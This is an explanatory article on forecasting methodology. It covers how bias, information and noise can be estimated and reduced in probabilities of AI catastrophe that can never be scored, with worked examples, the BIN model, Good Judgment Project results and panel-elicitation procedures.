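# Noise reduction in AI risk estimates that can never be checked

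## AI risk questions that never resolve, and the three kinds of error

An AI risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to a harmful outcome of artificial intelligence, for example a 5% chance that AI systems kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. The estimates people give in surveys, in forecasting tournaments and on public websites differ enormously. When forecasters disagree about an election or a storm, anyone can later compare their numbers with what happened. No such check is possible for the most serious questions about AI. Noise reduction is an attempt to improve the estimates anyway, by finding and removing disagreement that comes from accidents of judgment, such as a forecaster's mood on the day.

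### Why nobody can score the answers

Forecasting research depends on scoring forecasts. Tournament organisers put questions to a panel (a group of human or machine forecasters who answer the same question), wait for the outcomes, and compute how close each forecaster came. Organisers use the scores to decide whom to trust, and forecasters use them to see where they go wrong. A question is unresolvable if its answer will come too late to score the forecasters, or will never come. AI risk questions end up unresolvable for several reasons.

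The simplest obstacle to checking a forecast is a distant resolution date. Since 2018, Metaculus, a website where volunteers publish probabilities, has carried a series of questions on catastrophes by 2100, defined as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the person who developed the series, puts the combined forecast for a catastrophe caused by AI at 6.16% in September 2023, about double the 3.06% of June 2022. Many people would survive such a catastrophe and could settle the question. But forecasters who think the risk is small must wait until 2100 for a "no", and most of today's forecasters will be dead by then.

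A question about human extinction can never resolve yes, because nobody would be left to record the answer. In 2017 a Metaculus user called jzima opened the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which is scheduled to resolve on 2 January 2100. About 1,800 forecasters have since answered it, with a combined forecast of 1%. A narrower Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, has the same problem in practice, since a few thousand scattered survivors would be unlikely to maintain the website.

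Policy questions can't be resolved even over short horizons. "How many lives would this rule save?" compares what happens with the rule to what happens without it, and only one of these can be observed. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Reciprocal Scoring*, where they asked panels of superforecasters (people whom organisers selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments) to estimate how 13 US government policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021. They warn against estimating a policy's effect by asking for two forecasts, such as deaths with a mask mandate and deaths without one, scoring whichever condition comes true, and taking the difference. Governments are most likely to mandate masks when an epidemic is already bad, so a forecaster who firmly believes that masks save lives may still correctly predict more deaths with a mandate. A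 licensing rule for large AI training runs raises the same problem, because a government that adopts one has probably just been alarmed by something, and the long horizon adds a further difficulty.

Some AI questions sit closer to hand. Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive (AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) could resolve within the forecasters' lifetimes. Even here Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. (Language models did the primary drafting of that report, under human direction and with human fact-checking, which is a reason to lean on it for the state of the field and less for fine judgments.)

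Researchers could instead ask questions that do resolve. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that short-run questions get prompt and rigorous answers, but that people can dispute whether those answers have any bearing on the long-run danger.

### How scoring works when it works

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a person assigns to a clearly described event with a deadline, such as 0.3 for rain in Paris tomorrow. The base rate is how often that kind of event has happened in the past. If it rained on 120 of the last 365 days, the base rate is about 33%. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so forecasters must start from some other class of events, such as species extinctions or new technologies in general. That choice can change the starting estimate a lot before anyone has considered evidence about AI.

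Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of 100 events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance, about 30 happen. Ville Satopää, a forecasting researcher at the business school INSEAD, told Knowledge at Wharton that calibration can be tested for anyone who has made many forecasts on different events. It cannot be tested on a single event. Perfectly calibrated forecasts can also be of little use, as when someone forecasts a 33% chance of rain every day in a city where it rains on a third of days.

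The Brier score, which measures more than calibration, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 0.3 forecast of rain scores 0.09 on a dry day and 0.49 on a wet one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock double the figure, so their scale runs from 0 to 2. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores nearer zero are better. The same forecast scores −0.36 on a dry day and −1.20 on a wet one.

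The Brier score and the log score diverge at small probabilities, where most AI risk estimates lie. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% and another 0.1%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, which are nearly equal even though the second forecaster thought the event ten times less likely. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said zero would get a Brier score of 1 and could recover on later questions, but her log score would be minus infinity, and no later forecast could raise it. For this reason Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic rules for existential risk.

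Both scores are "proper", meaning that honest reporting is the best strategy, and for the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let q be the best-informed probability, the one that someone with all the evidence available today would give. Nobody knows q, but it serves as the target. A forecaster who reports p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The rest is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by reporting her best guess at q.

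The proof fails for extinction. If no one collects the score in the world where the event happens, the term q(1 − p)² drops out and leaves (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = 0 for any q. A Metaculus commenter, quoted in the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, recommended this strategy for the extinction question in what they called a "pseudo humorous comment". Others in the discussion thought the incentive was too small to matter. One multiplied a 6% chance that Metaculus exists in 2100 by a 1% chance that a given user is alive and a 15% chance that the user still cares, and got roughly one in ten thousand. That is a fair reply to the worry about cheating, but it also means that the score gives nobody a reason to be careful.

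### Bias, information, noise and spread

Without outcomes, we have only the panel's answers to work with, so it matters what kinds of error they contain. Bias is error in one direction that a whole panel shares. If every member tends to overestimate dangers, the average will be too high, and adding more members with the same tendency will not help. Slanted wording can also cause bias, because it can push everyone who reads the question in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone, with the definition of the technology held fixed, can shift expert estimates of its arrival by ten to fifteen years.

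Information is the variation in forecasts that correlates with outcomes. Satopää illustrates it with three people. The first never follows the news and so answers around 50% to every political question. The second reads widely and leans towards what will occur. The third owns a crystal ball, answers 0% or 100%, and is always right. The better-informed forecasts vary more from question to question, and this variation is good.

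Noise is the part of the variation in forecasts that is unrelated to what happens. It pushes some forecasts up and others down, and knowing more about the forecaster doesn't help predict which. In the same interview, Satopää's co-author Barbara Mellers gave headaches, moods and a quarrel with one's spouse as causes. The surest way to see noise is to ask one person the same question twice when they have learned nothing in between. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021), cites software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

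Spread is the observed variation among forecasts, which anyone can compute from the answers. It may contain both noise and information, and the two can't be separated using the answers alone. The Metaculus forecast for an AI catastrophe doubled between June 2022 and September 2023, a period in which AI systems improved quickly and also became front-page news. The forecasters may have learned something, or they may have been swayed by the public mood. Spread among people at one moment has the same ambiguity, though Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. This suggests that differences in knowledge don't explain all of the spread.

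### The back of the target

*Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, gives the best-known statement of the idea that noise might be measurable without outcomes. It describes four teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, each team sharing one rifle and each friend firing one shot. Team A's shots cluster on the bullseye. Team B's cluster just as tightly but off to one side, as they would if the gunsight were bent. Team C's scatter widely around the bullseye, and Team D's scatter widely around a point away from it. From the back of the targets, where the holes are visible but the bullseye is not, nobody can tell whether Team A or Team B shot better. Anybody can still see that C and D are noisy and that A and B are not, and can measure the scatter as well as from the front. *Noise* relies on this property because it draws many of its conclusions from judgments whose true answer is "unknown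 or even unknowable".

Reducing noise could make AI risk estimates more accurate even if nobody ever learns the right answer. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Kahneman said that the overall error in a set of measurements is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose a group of inflation forecasters' errors average 3 points too high, with a standard deviation of 4. Their mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. If the standard deviation halves and the bias stays the same, the error falls to 9 + 4 = 13. The error would also fall by 12 if the bias were zero or 30, so we can know that the forecasts have improved without knowing the true value. Evidence from tournaments with known outcomes suggests the gain can be large. Satopää and Mellers used a statistical model to attribute about half of superforecasters' advantage over ordinary forecasters to lower noise.

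Kahneman and colleagues use "noise" for all of the scatter in a set of judgments. That is harmless at a shooting range, where everyone aims at the same visible point, but forecasters know different things, so some of the scatter in their estimates reflects information. An observer behind the target, where the bullseye isn't visible, sees only the total spread, while the expected gain in accuracy comes only from removing the part that is noise. Removing information makes a panel more uniform and less accurate, which would look like progress to that observer.

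From behind the target, Team B looks better than Team C, although only C's shots are centred on the bullseye. A method that rewards tight clusters will always favour B. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who have high hopes of reducing noise in existential risk estimates, concede that agreement between teams of forecasters "is no guarantee of truth" and may reflect shared misconceptions.

The metaphor also assumes a bullseye. John Kay's essay on *Noise*, *Book Review* (2021), describes the world of the book as "one of bullseyes waiting to be hit". That description seems right for a diagnosis or a sales figure. But the only bullseye available for the chance of an AI catastrophe is q, which is an idealisation, and some critics reject such probabilities altogether.

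### A panel of five

An invented panel makes these points concrete. Five forecasters, working separately, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. Their scores are easy to work out for either future:

| Forecast | Brier score, no catastrophe | Brier score, catastrophe | Log score, no catastrophe | Log score, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
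| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.960 | −0.020 | −3.91 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.511 | −0.92 |

If no catastrophe happens, the 0.1% forecaster scores best and the 40% forecaster worst. If one happens, the order reverses. Nobody knows today which it will be. Even in 2100, a single outcome would not settle much, because an event with a 40% chance fails to happen 60% of the time.

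The same five numbers could arise in three different situations. In the first, the forecasters have read the same material and differ only in temperament and their mood that day. Their spread is then noise, and some middle value will probably do better than most of them. In the second, the 40% forecaster has seen evidence that the other four lack. Her distance from them is then information, and a rule that pulls her towards the middle discards the panel's best evidence. In the third, q is 60% and all five share a habit of thought that lowers their estimates. The panel is then biased, and no average of its answers will come near q.

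The panel's spread is realistic. On the Metaculus question about AI and a population below 5,000, the 44 forecasters have a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%, which is possible only if many of them gave very high numbers. Talking doesn't reliably resolve such disagreements. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters did not materially move either side.

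Someone who wanted to improve the panel's answer would go through these steps:

1. Learn from tournaments with known outcomes how much of forecasters' error is noise.
2. Collect the five judgments independently.
3. Measure the noise in them.
4. Combine them into one number.
5. Check the estimates against the laws of probability and repair them.
6. Score the forecasters against one another.
7. Estimate the panel's bias from related questions that do resolve.
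8. Judge whether any agreement that results is a sign of accuracy.

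## What an accuracy decomposition can show without outcomes

An accuracy decomposition splits the error in a set of forecasts into parts that have different causes. The simplest one is the rule that Kahneman gave on Clearer Thinking, usually called the error equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. For several judgments of one quantity the equation is plain arithmetic, and a few lines show which part of it needs the truth. Say that forecasters report p₁ to pₙ, that their mean is m, and that the right answer is q. Each error pⱼ − q equals (pⱼ − m) + (m − q). Squaring the errors and averaging them gives

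average of (pⱼ − q)² = (m − q)² + average of (pⱼ − m)².

The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The bias term contains the unknown q, so nobody can compute it, but the noise term depends only on the answers.

The invented panel that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40% has a mean of 10.6% and a standard deviation of 15.1 percentage points. Its noise term is 228 (in squared percentage points) whatever q is. Noise makes up three quarters of the error if q is 2%, which gives a bias term of 74, but less than a tenth if q is 60%, which gives a bias term of 2,438. We can therefore calculate from the answers alone how much error the scatter adds, but not what share of the total error it makes up.

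If every member moves halfway towards the mean, the noise term drops by 171 and the bias term doesn't change, so the mean squared error is certain to fall. It is certain only because the mean stays the same. Suppose instead that the other four persuade the 40% forecaster to lower her estimate to 2%. The noise term falls from 228 to 13, but if she had the best evidence and q is 40%, the mean squared error rises from 1,091 to 1,380. Treating all of a panel's scatter as noise assumes that no member knows anything relevant that the others don't.

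Scoring one forecaster on many questions brings out what that assumption hides. Let Y be 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't. Her average Brier score is

(mean of p − mean of Y)² + Var(Y) + Var(p) − 2 Cov(p, Y).

The variance of her forecasts makes the score worse, and their covariance with the outcomes, which measures how much the two rise and fall together, makes it better. We can calculate the mean of p and Var(p) from her forecasts alone. Everything else in the formula needs outcomes, including the covariance, the only term that could show that her forecasts vary for a good reason.

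### Two coins that look the same

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the point with a game. In each of many rounds, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Two heads come up in a quarter of rounds on average, so a forecaster who has no information about the tosses should say 25% every time.

Ana sees the first toss before she answers. She says 0% after a tail and 50% after a head. Her forecasts have a variance of 0.0625, and their covariance with the outcomes is also 0.0625, so all the variation is information. Ben sees a toss of an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the real one. He also says 0% after a tail and 50% after a head, and his forecasts have the same mean and variance as Ana's. But their covariance with the outcomes is zero, so all his variation is noise.

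Ana's and Ben's records are both random strings of 0% and 50% forecasts, so nobody could tell them apart without the outcomes. With the outcomes, Ana's average Brier score is 0.125 and Ben's is 0.25, while somebody who always says 25% gets 0.1875. If an organiser who wanted consistency replaced every forecast with the forecaster's own average, Ben's score would improve by 0.0625 and Ana's would worsen by the same amount.

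Most forecasters' estimates contain both information and noise. Suppose Cleo sees one real toss and one unrelated toss and believes that both count. She says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. Her forecasts have a variance of 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is information and 0.125 is noise. She knows as much as Ana does, yet she scores 0.25, no better than Ben. Bias is separate from both information and noise. A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% if he sees nothing, and 0% or 60% if he sees the first toss. His average is too high in both cases.

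### The BIN model

Nobody can list the signals behind a forecast about a war or a currency the way one can list coin tosses, so Satopää and colleagues replace the tosses with a statistical model called BIN, for bias, information and noise. They imagine adding up all the past and future signals that bear on an event into one number, Z∗. The event happens if and only if Z∗ is above zero. Z∗ follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean μ∗, so the base rate of the event is Φ(μ∗), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For example, a mean of −0.88 gives a base rate of 19%.

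A forecaster picks up some of the relevant signals and some irrelevant ones, and her reading of the total is another normally distributed number, Z. Four quantities describe the readings of a group of forecasters:

- Bias, μ, is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z∗.
- Information, γ, is Cov(Z, Z∗). It runs from 0, for a forecaster who knows nothing, to 1, for one who is omniscient.
- Noise, δ, is Var(Z) − γ, the variation in her reading that remains after subtracting the information. It has no upper limit.
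- Shared covariance, ρ, is the covariance between the readings of two members of the group. It can come from shared knowledge or from shared mistakes.

The forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), which is correct for someone with no bias or noise, because the signals she hasn't seen then have a variance of 1 − γ. The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, and so report as if they had none. It needs this assumption because a forecaster who knew how noisy she was would discount her own reading, and her forecasts would look the same as those of a noise-free forecaster with less information, γ²/(γ + δ). Satopää and colleagues argue that the assumption is more plausible under a proper scoring rule, since forecasters trying to win would already have removed the errors they knew about. Forecasters who answer questions about extinction don't have this incentive.

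The model works with readings rather than probabilities because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. When a group's bias pushes its forecasts towards zero, they have little room to scatter, so a large bias can look like low noise. The readings are on the probit scale, which has no upper or lower limit.

Satopää and colleagues also treat the members of a group as interchangeable, with the same levels of bias, information and noise. This matters for AI risk, where some people are consistently more worried than others. A panel of pessimists and optimists could have an average bias of zero, and their stable disagreement would appear mostly as noise even if no member ever changed her mind.

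Finally, the model requires questions to be independent and to share one base rate. Satopää and colleagues checked independence in their data by correlating forecasts on more than 1,200 pairs of questions in each experimental condition, and found an average correlation of 0.12. In simulations, their method still recovered roughly the right values under mild to moderate dependence and with non-normal data. The method estimates all the quantities from forecasts and outcomes together. The frequency of "yes" outcomes determines μ∗, and the tendency of forecasts to be higher when the answer turns out to be yes determines γ.

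### What the Good Judgment Project data showed

The team applied the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. A typical question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Satopää and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and recoded them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Each comparison between groups covers 87 to 191 questions, and the main results use the forecasts people held 30 days before each question resolved.

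The project had tried three ways of improving forecasts. Training was a tutorial on probability, with advice such as starting from similar past events and averaging estimates from several sources. Teaming let forecasters see and debate one another's predictions, though each still made their own. Selection took the most accurate 2% of forecasters each year, called them superforecasters, and had them work together the next year. The project assigned people to training and teams at random, but not to the superforecaster group.

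The table gives the estimated reduction in the comparison group's Brier score from each component, and the estimated probability that the size of the bias fell.

| Comparison | Questions | Less noise | Less bias | More information | Probability that bias fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 191 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 86% |
| Training, people in teams | 87 | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 77% |
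| Teaming, untrained people | 87 | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 99% |
| Teaming, trained people | 191 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% | over 99% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 140 | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 73% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 140 | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% | 90% |

In all six comparisons, the probability that noise fell was practically 100%. Only teaming clearly lowered bias. The superforecasters' estimated bias was close to zero, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that it was lower than trained teams' bias. The designers of the training meant it to correct biases such as neglect of base rates, but oddly, nearly all of its benefit came from lower noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it helped people turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently, but they warn that such explanations are easy to find afterwards.

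They then asked how much of the error each component was responsible for, by comparing each group with an imaginary one that had no bias, no noise and full information. Noise accounted for roughly 50% of the Brier score, and bias and missing information for about 25% each. The 50% is easy to misread, because each component's contribution depends on the order in which the components are removed. Imagine forecasters who know nothing and whose extreme noise makes them say 0% or 100% at random. Their expected score is 0.5. Without the noise, they say 50% every time and score 0.25, and giving them full information then brings the score to 0. But if they get full information first, the noise still makes their forecasts random, and the score stays at 0.5 until the noise is removed. Removing noise therefore lowers the score by 0.25 in one order and by 0.5 in the other. Satopää and colleagues average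 each component's contribution over all possible orders, a method from game theory called the Shapley value.

The 50% is an average of this sort, and it includes orders in which the forecasters have already become omniscient, which real organisers can't bring about. With the estimates for untrained individuals (μ∗ = −0.89, μ = 0.46, γ = 0.34, δ = 0.91), the paper's formula for the expected score implies that removing all the noise and nothing else would cut the score by about 38%. That is still a large gain, about twice what removing the bias alone would bring.

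Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before resolution and found that the balance between the components shifted. Noise reduction mattered throughout, but teams reduced bias more when the deadline was far off and gained more information when it was near, as relevant news came in. Around ten days before resolution, the superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams, apparently because they cut small probabilities to almost zero. The researchers suspect that people who want to finish first will lower a 5% forecast to 0.5%, since the gamble usually succeeds. Most estimates of AI catastrophe lie in the range where that temptation is strongest.

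All of these components are outputs of a model, and the authors acknowledge that the noise term may include systematic effects they left out. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how robust such estimates are. The researchers trained copies of one language model with five different scoring rules and tested them on 965 resolved questions from a set with horizons of 7 to 90 days. The copies trained on the Brier score and the log score were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653. By the study's estimates, however, the Brier-trained copy gained mainly from more information, while the log-trained copy was the least noisy of the trained copies. This difference held when the researchers changed how they evaluated the forecasts and when they repeated the training with new random seeds. The estimates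 for two of the other copies were more sensitive to the evaluation method. Although the researchers had an outcome for every test question, they still describe the components as estimated rather than observed.

### Three numbers for five unknowns

Now take the outcomes away. Suppose that a large panel answers a very long list of questions and none of them ever resolves. Converting each reported probability back to the probit scale gives Z/√(1 − γ). In the BIN model these values follow a joint normal distribution, and means, variances and covariances describe such a distribution completely. So the forecasts can tell us three numbers and no more:

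- the mean, (μ∗ + μ)/√(1 − γ)
- the variance, (γ + δ)/(1 − γ)
- the covariance between two forecasters on the same question, ρ/(1 − γ)

The five unknowns are μ∗, μ, γ, δ and ρ. Adding forecasters or questions makes the three numbers more precise but does not produce a fourth.

Bias cannot be estimated without outcomes, because μ∗ and μ appear only as a sum. On the probit scale, the five AI forecasts average −1.80, which corresponds to a probability of 3.6%. Suppose that a panel averaged −1.80 over a whole class of such questions and, for simplicity, that γ is 0. That average could reflect a base rate of 3.6% and no bias, a base rate of 0.1% and an upward bias of 1.29, or a base rate of 60% and a downward bias of 2.05. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion about one-off forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. They explain that bias is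 an error relative to the base rate, which nobody can estimate without outcomes.

Information and noise can trade places too. The two panels below have no bias and face questions with a base rate of 50%.

| | Panel that knows nothing | Panel that knows something |
|---|---|---|
| Information, γ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Noise, δ | 1 | 0.4 |
| Shared covariance, ρ | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Mean of the forecasts (probit scale) | 0 | 0 |
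| Variance of the forecasts | 1/1 = 1 | 0.7/0.7 = 1 |
| Covariance between forecasters | 0.2/1 = 0.2 | 0.14/0.7 = 0.2 |
| Expected Brier score of one member | 0.333 | 0.252 |
| Expected Brier score of a large panel's average | 0.277 | 0.171 |

The two panels' forecasts have the same mean, variance and covariance, so no statistic computed from the forecasts can tell the panels apart. One panel contains no information, and its pooled forecast is worse than saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The other panel's pooled forecast is far better than that. Each pooled forecast is the average of the panel's probit values, converted back to a probability. The example proves that outcomes are necessary to tell such panels apart within the BIN model, and a looser model with more unknowns would make the problem worse.

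The forecasts do set some limits, though. Average the readings of a very large panel, so that individual quirks cancel. The average has variance ρ, and its covariance with Z∗ is γ. The square of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two variances, and Z∗ has variance 1, so

γ² ≤ ρ.

For a panel of n members the limit is slightly looser, γ² ≤ ρ + (γ + δ − ρ)/n. If every member knew a lot about the outcome, their forecasts would have to move together, because they would all be tracking the same thing. So if the forecasts of a large panel hardly move together, its members can't each know much about the outcome.

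In the example, the forecasts fix ρ at 0.2(1 − γ), so the inequality keeps γ at or below 0.36. Because the variance is 1, δ = 1 − 2γ, and the noise must be at least 0.28. Forecasts alone can therefore prove that a panel is noisy and set a minimum for the noise. The variance above that minimum could still be either noise or information. In their 2022 paper, Satopää and colleagues pool forecasts on a single question using a related fact, that extreme disagreement is possible only if some of it is noise.

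The inequality γ² ≤ ρ limits how much information forecasters can have but sets no minimum, because γ = 0 satisfies it however large ρ is. Panel members who all read the same misleading articles can raise and lower their forecasts together without having any information about the outcomes. So if a panel of AI experts agrees about which scenarios are more dangerous, its members could have a lot of information, but their agreement doesn't show that they have any.

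A real panel on AI risk is worse off than this because it may answer only one question. Covariance is the tendency to move together from question to question, so it can't be estimated from one question. The five forecasters in the example give us only two numbers, a mean and a spread, for the same five unknowns. Adding more AI questions helps only somewhat, because the BIN model assumes that questions are independent. Answers about AI-enabled pandemics, loss of control and human extinction all depend on how capable AI systems become. Satopää and colleagues raise the same problem with macroeconomic forecasts, where one underlying process may drive all the events.

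### The objection that one-off events have no error to decompose

Some critics would reject this algebra from the start because they think a singular event either happens or doesn't, and a probability such as 30% can't be right or wrong about it. Satopää and colleagues accept much of this. They write that separating noise from bias in forecasts of a single event is "difficult, arguably impossible". Their example is the 70% chance that the forecaster Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton of winning the 2016 presidential election. Nobody can rerun the election, so nobody will ever know whether that number was accurate or, if it wasn't, whether bias or noise caused the error.

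They reply that the objection doesn't extend to a collection of such events. The Good Judgment Project's questions were also about supposedly unique events, from the Syrian civil war to the extent of Arctic sea ice. The project found traits associated with accuracy, and it raised accuracy by training people and putting them in teams. Both should have been impossible if probabilities for such events were meaningless.

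This is a sound answer to somebody who rejects all probabilities for unique events, and it removes one reason for dismissing estimates of AI risk. But it depends on pooling many unique events whose outcomes are known. An AI catastrophe by 2100 belongs in the pool only if forecasters' bias, information and noise are the same for it as for the events already there. The BIN model assumes this within a tournament, where every question is about a change to the status quo within months, but nobody can check the assumption for a question that resolves in 74 years.

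### Why the 50% figure does not carry over to 2100

The Good Judgment Project found that half of the error in forecasts made 30 days ahead was noise. We can't assume the same share for AI risk estimates that extend to the end of the century, about 27,000 days away.

The main obstacle is bias, because the share of error that comes from noise depends on how large the bias is. In the five-person panel, noise fell from three quarters of the error to less than a tenth as the bias grew. Satopää and colleagues could estimate the bias for the tournament questions because they knew how often change had happened, but AI catastrophe has no base rate to compare with. The little evidence we have on timing is also discouraging, since bias reduction mattered more towards the far end of the 60 days. A trend over 60 days is a poor guide to a trend over 74 years, but if it continued, the bias, which forecasts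 alone can't reveal, would grow.

The 50% is also a share of the distance to perfect foresight. Thirty days before an event, when much of what will decide it has already happened, superforecasters had an estimated γ of 0.60. Much of what will decide whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 hasn't happened yet, so no forecaster can get near that level. Removing the noise from the uninformed panel in the table above cuts each member's score by a quarter, from 0.333 to 0.25. No further improvement is possible without information that may not exist yet.

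Noise reduction could be more valuable at long horizons. Satopää and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper that people are "often roughly equally ignorant about far-off futures". If so, hardly any of the disagreement about 2100 reflects private knowledge, and a panel loses little by treating all of it as noise. For long-range questions, they advise giving forecasters relevant base rates to reduce bias, then averaging the answers. Their evidence for equal ignorance comes from geopolitical questions with horizons of about two months, where few people had inside knowledge. Disagreements about AI may be different, because an engineer who has seen unpublished test results, or a biologist who knows how hard it is to grow a pathogen, has information that most of a panel lacks. That information may bear only weakly on 2100, but nobody can measure how weakly until the outcomes are known.

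## Collecting judgments independently

Averaging cancels only the errors that forecasters don't share, so an organiser needs to think about how the panel's errors are related before collecting any estimates.

### How many independent people a panel is worth

Suppose that n forecasters estimate q, the best-informed probability. Their errors all have variance s², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The error of the panel's average then has variance

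s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

If m forecasters had unrelated errors, the variance for their average would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With 30 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, m is 30/9.7, or about 3.1. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so no panel with that correlation is worth more than about 3.3 independent people. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler pointed out this limit in 1985, in a study of the value of dependent sources of information.

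| Correlation of errors | 5 forecasters | 30 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Lowering the correlation usually helps more than adding people. Doubling the panel of 30 raises its effective number from 3.1 to 3.2, while halving the correlation raises it to 5.6. Drawing the 30 people from two communities can also help. If half come from each, and the correlation is 0.3 within each community and 0.1 between them, the effective number is 4.5.

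The correlation here is between errors, not forecasts, so nobody can calculate r without outcomes.

Shared errors also make a panel look more precise than it is. On average, the variance of the answers around their own mean is s²(1 − r), which shrinks as the correlation r rises. A standard error calculated from the spread of the 30 answers as if they were independent will be about 3.7 times too small when r is 0.3.

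### The procedure

The organiser begins by choosing the panel. Nobody knows who is best at estimating AI risk, and Karger and colleagues' 2022 plan for existential-risk tournaments lists the right mix of generalists and specialists as an unsolved problem. Confidence is a poor basis for choosing, because more confident individuals are no more accurate on average, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes consulting diverse groups as best practice, because members bring different perspectives and can question one another's reasoning. Diverse members are also less likely to share errors.

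The next step is to settle the wording of the question, because people who answer different questions will give different estimates even if their beliefs are the same. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% by 2120, and his definition covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential as well as extinction. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts from a large tournament on existential risk, warns that his figure isn't directly comparable with estimates of extinction by 2100. The question should state what counts as the event, what counts as AI causing it, and the deadline. Everyone should also answer in the same format, since members of the public have given far lower estimates of extinction when they answered in odds instead of percentages.

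Each member then writes down an estimate and the reasons for it before seeing anyone else's. Some protocols ask for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. The reasons should include where the information came from. If five people's reasons all trace back to one report, the organiser has found a source of correlated error without needing to know any outcomes.

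After everyone has answered, the organiser circulates the reasons without names. The others can do little with a bare estimate of 40%, but if its author explains that she has seen unpublished test results, they can ask what the tests measured and how much they bear on the risk by 2100. The discussion also reveals misreadings of the question, and it doesn't have to end in agreement.

Finally, the members give second estimates, again in private, and the organiser keeps both sets. The second estimates draw on more evidence, but the members have heard the same arguments, so their errors are probably more alike. If the errors of 30 forecasters have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, the error of their average has a variance of 0.23. If discussion then lowers each member's variance to 0.8 but raises the correlation to 0.5, the variance of the average rises to 0.41, so the average is less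 accurate even though every member is more accurate. At that correlation, the average would improve only if discussion cut each member's variance to below 0.44.

Those numbers are invented, and discussion could easily do better if it spread an important fact. But an organiser with no outcomes to check against can't tell which case applies, and one who threw away the first estimates can't even see how far people moved.

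### Delphi and IDEA

The procedure resembles two older ones. One is the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Ted Gordon developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s for problems that lacked quantitative data, according to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*. Participants never meet, but answer anonymously, receive feedback on the group's answers, and answer again, often over several rounds, before the organiser combines the results. *Individuals vs. BARD* explains that the anonymity is meant to limit the influence of powerful or dogmatic members.

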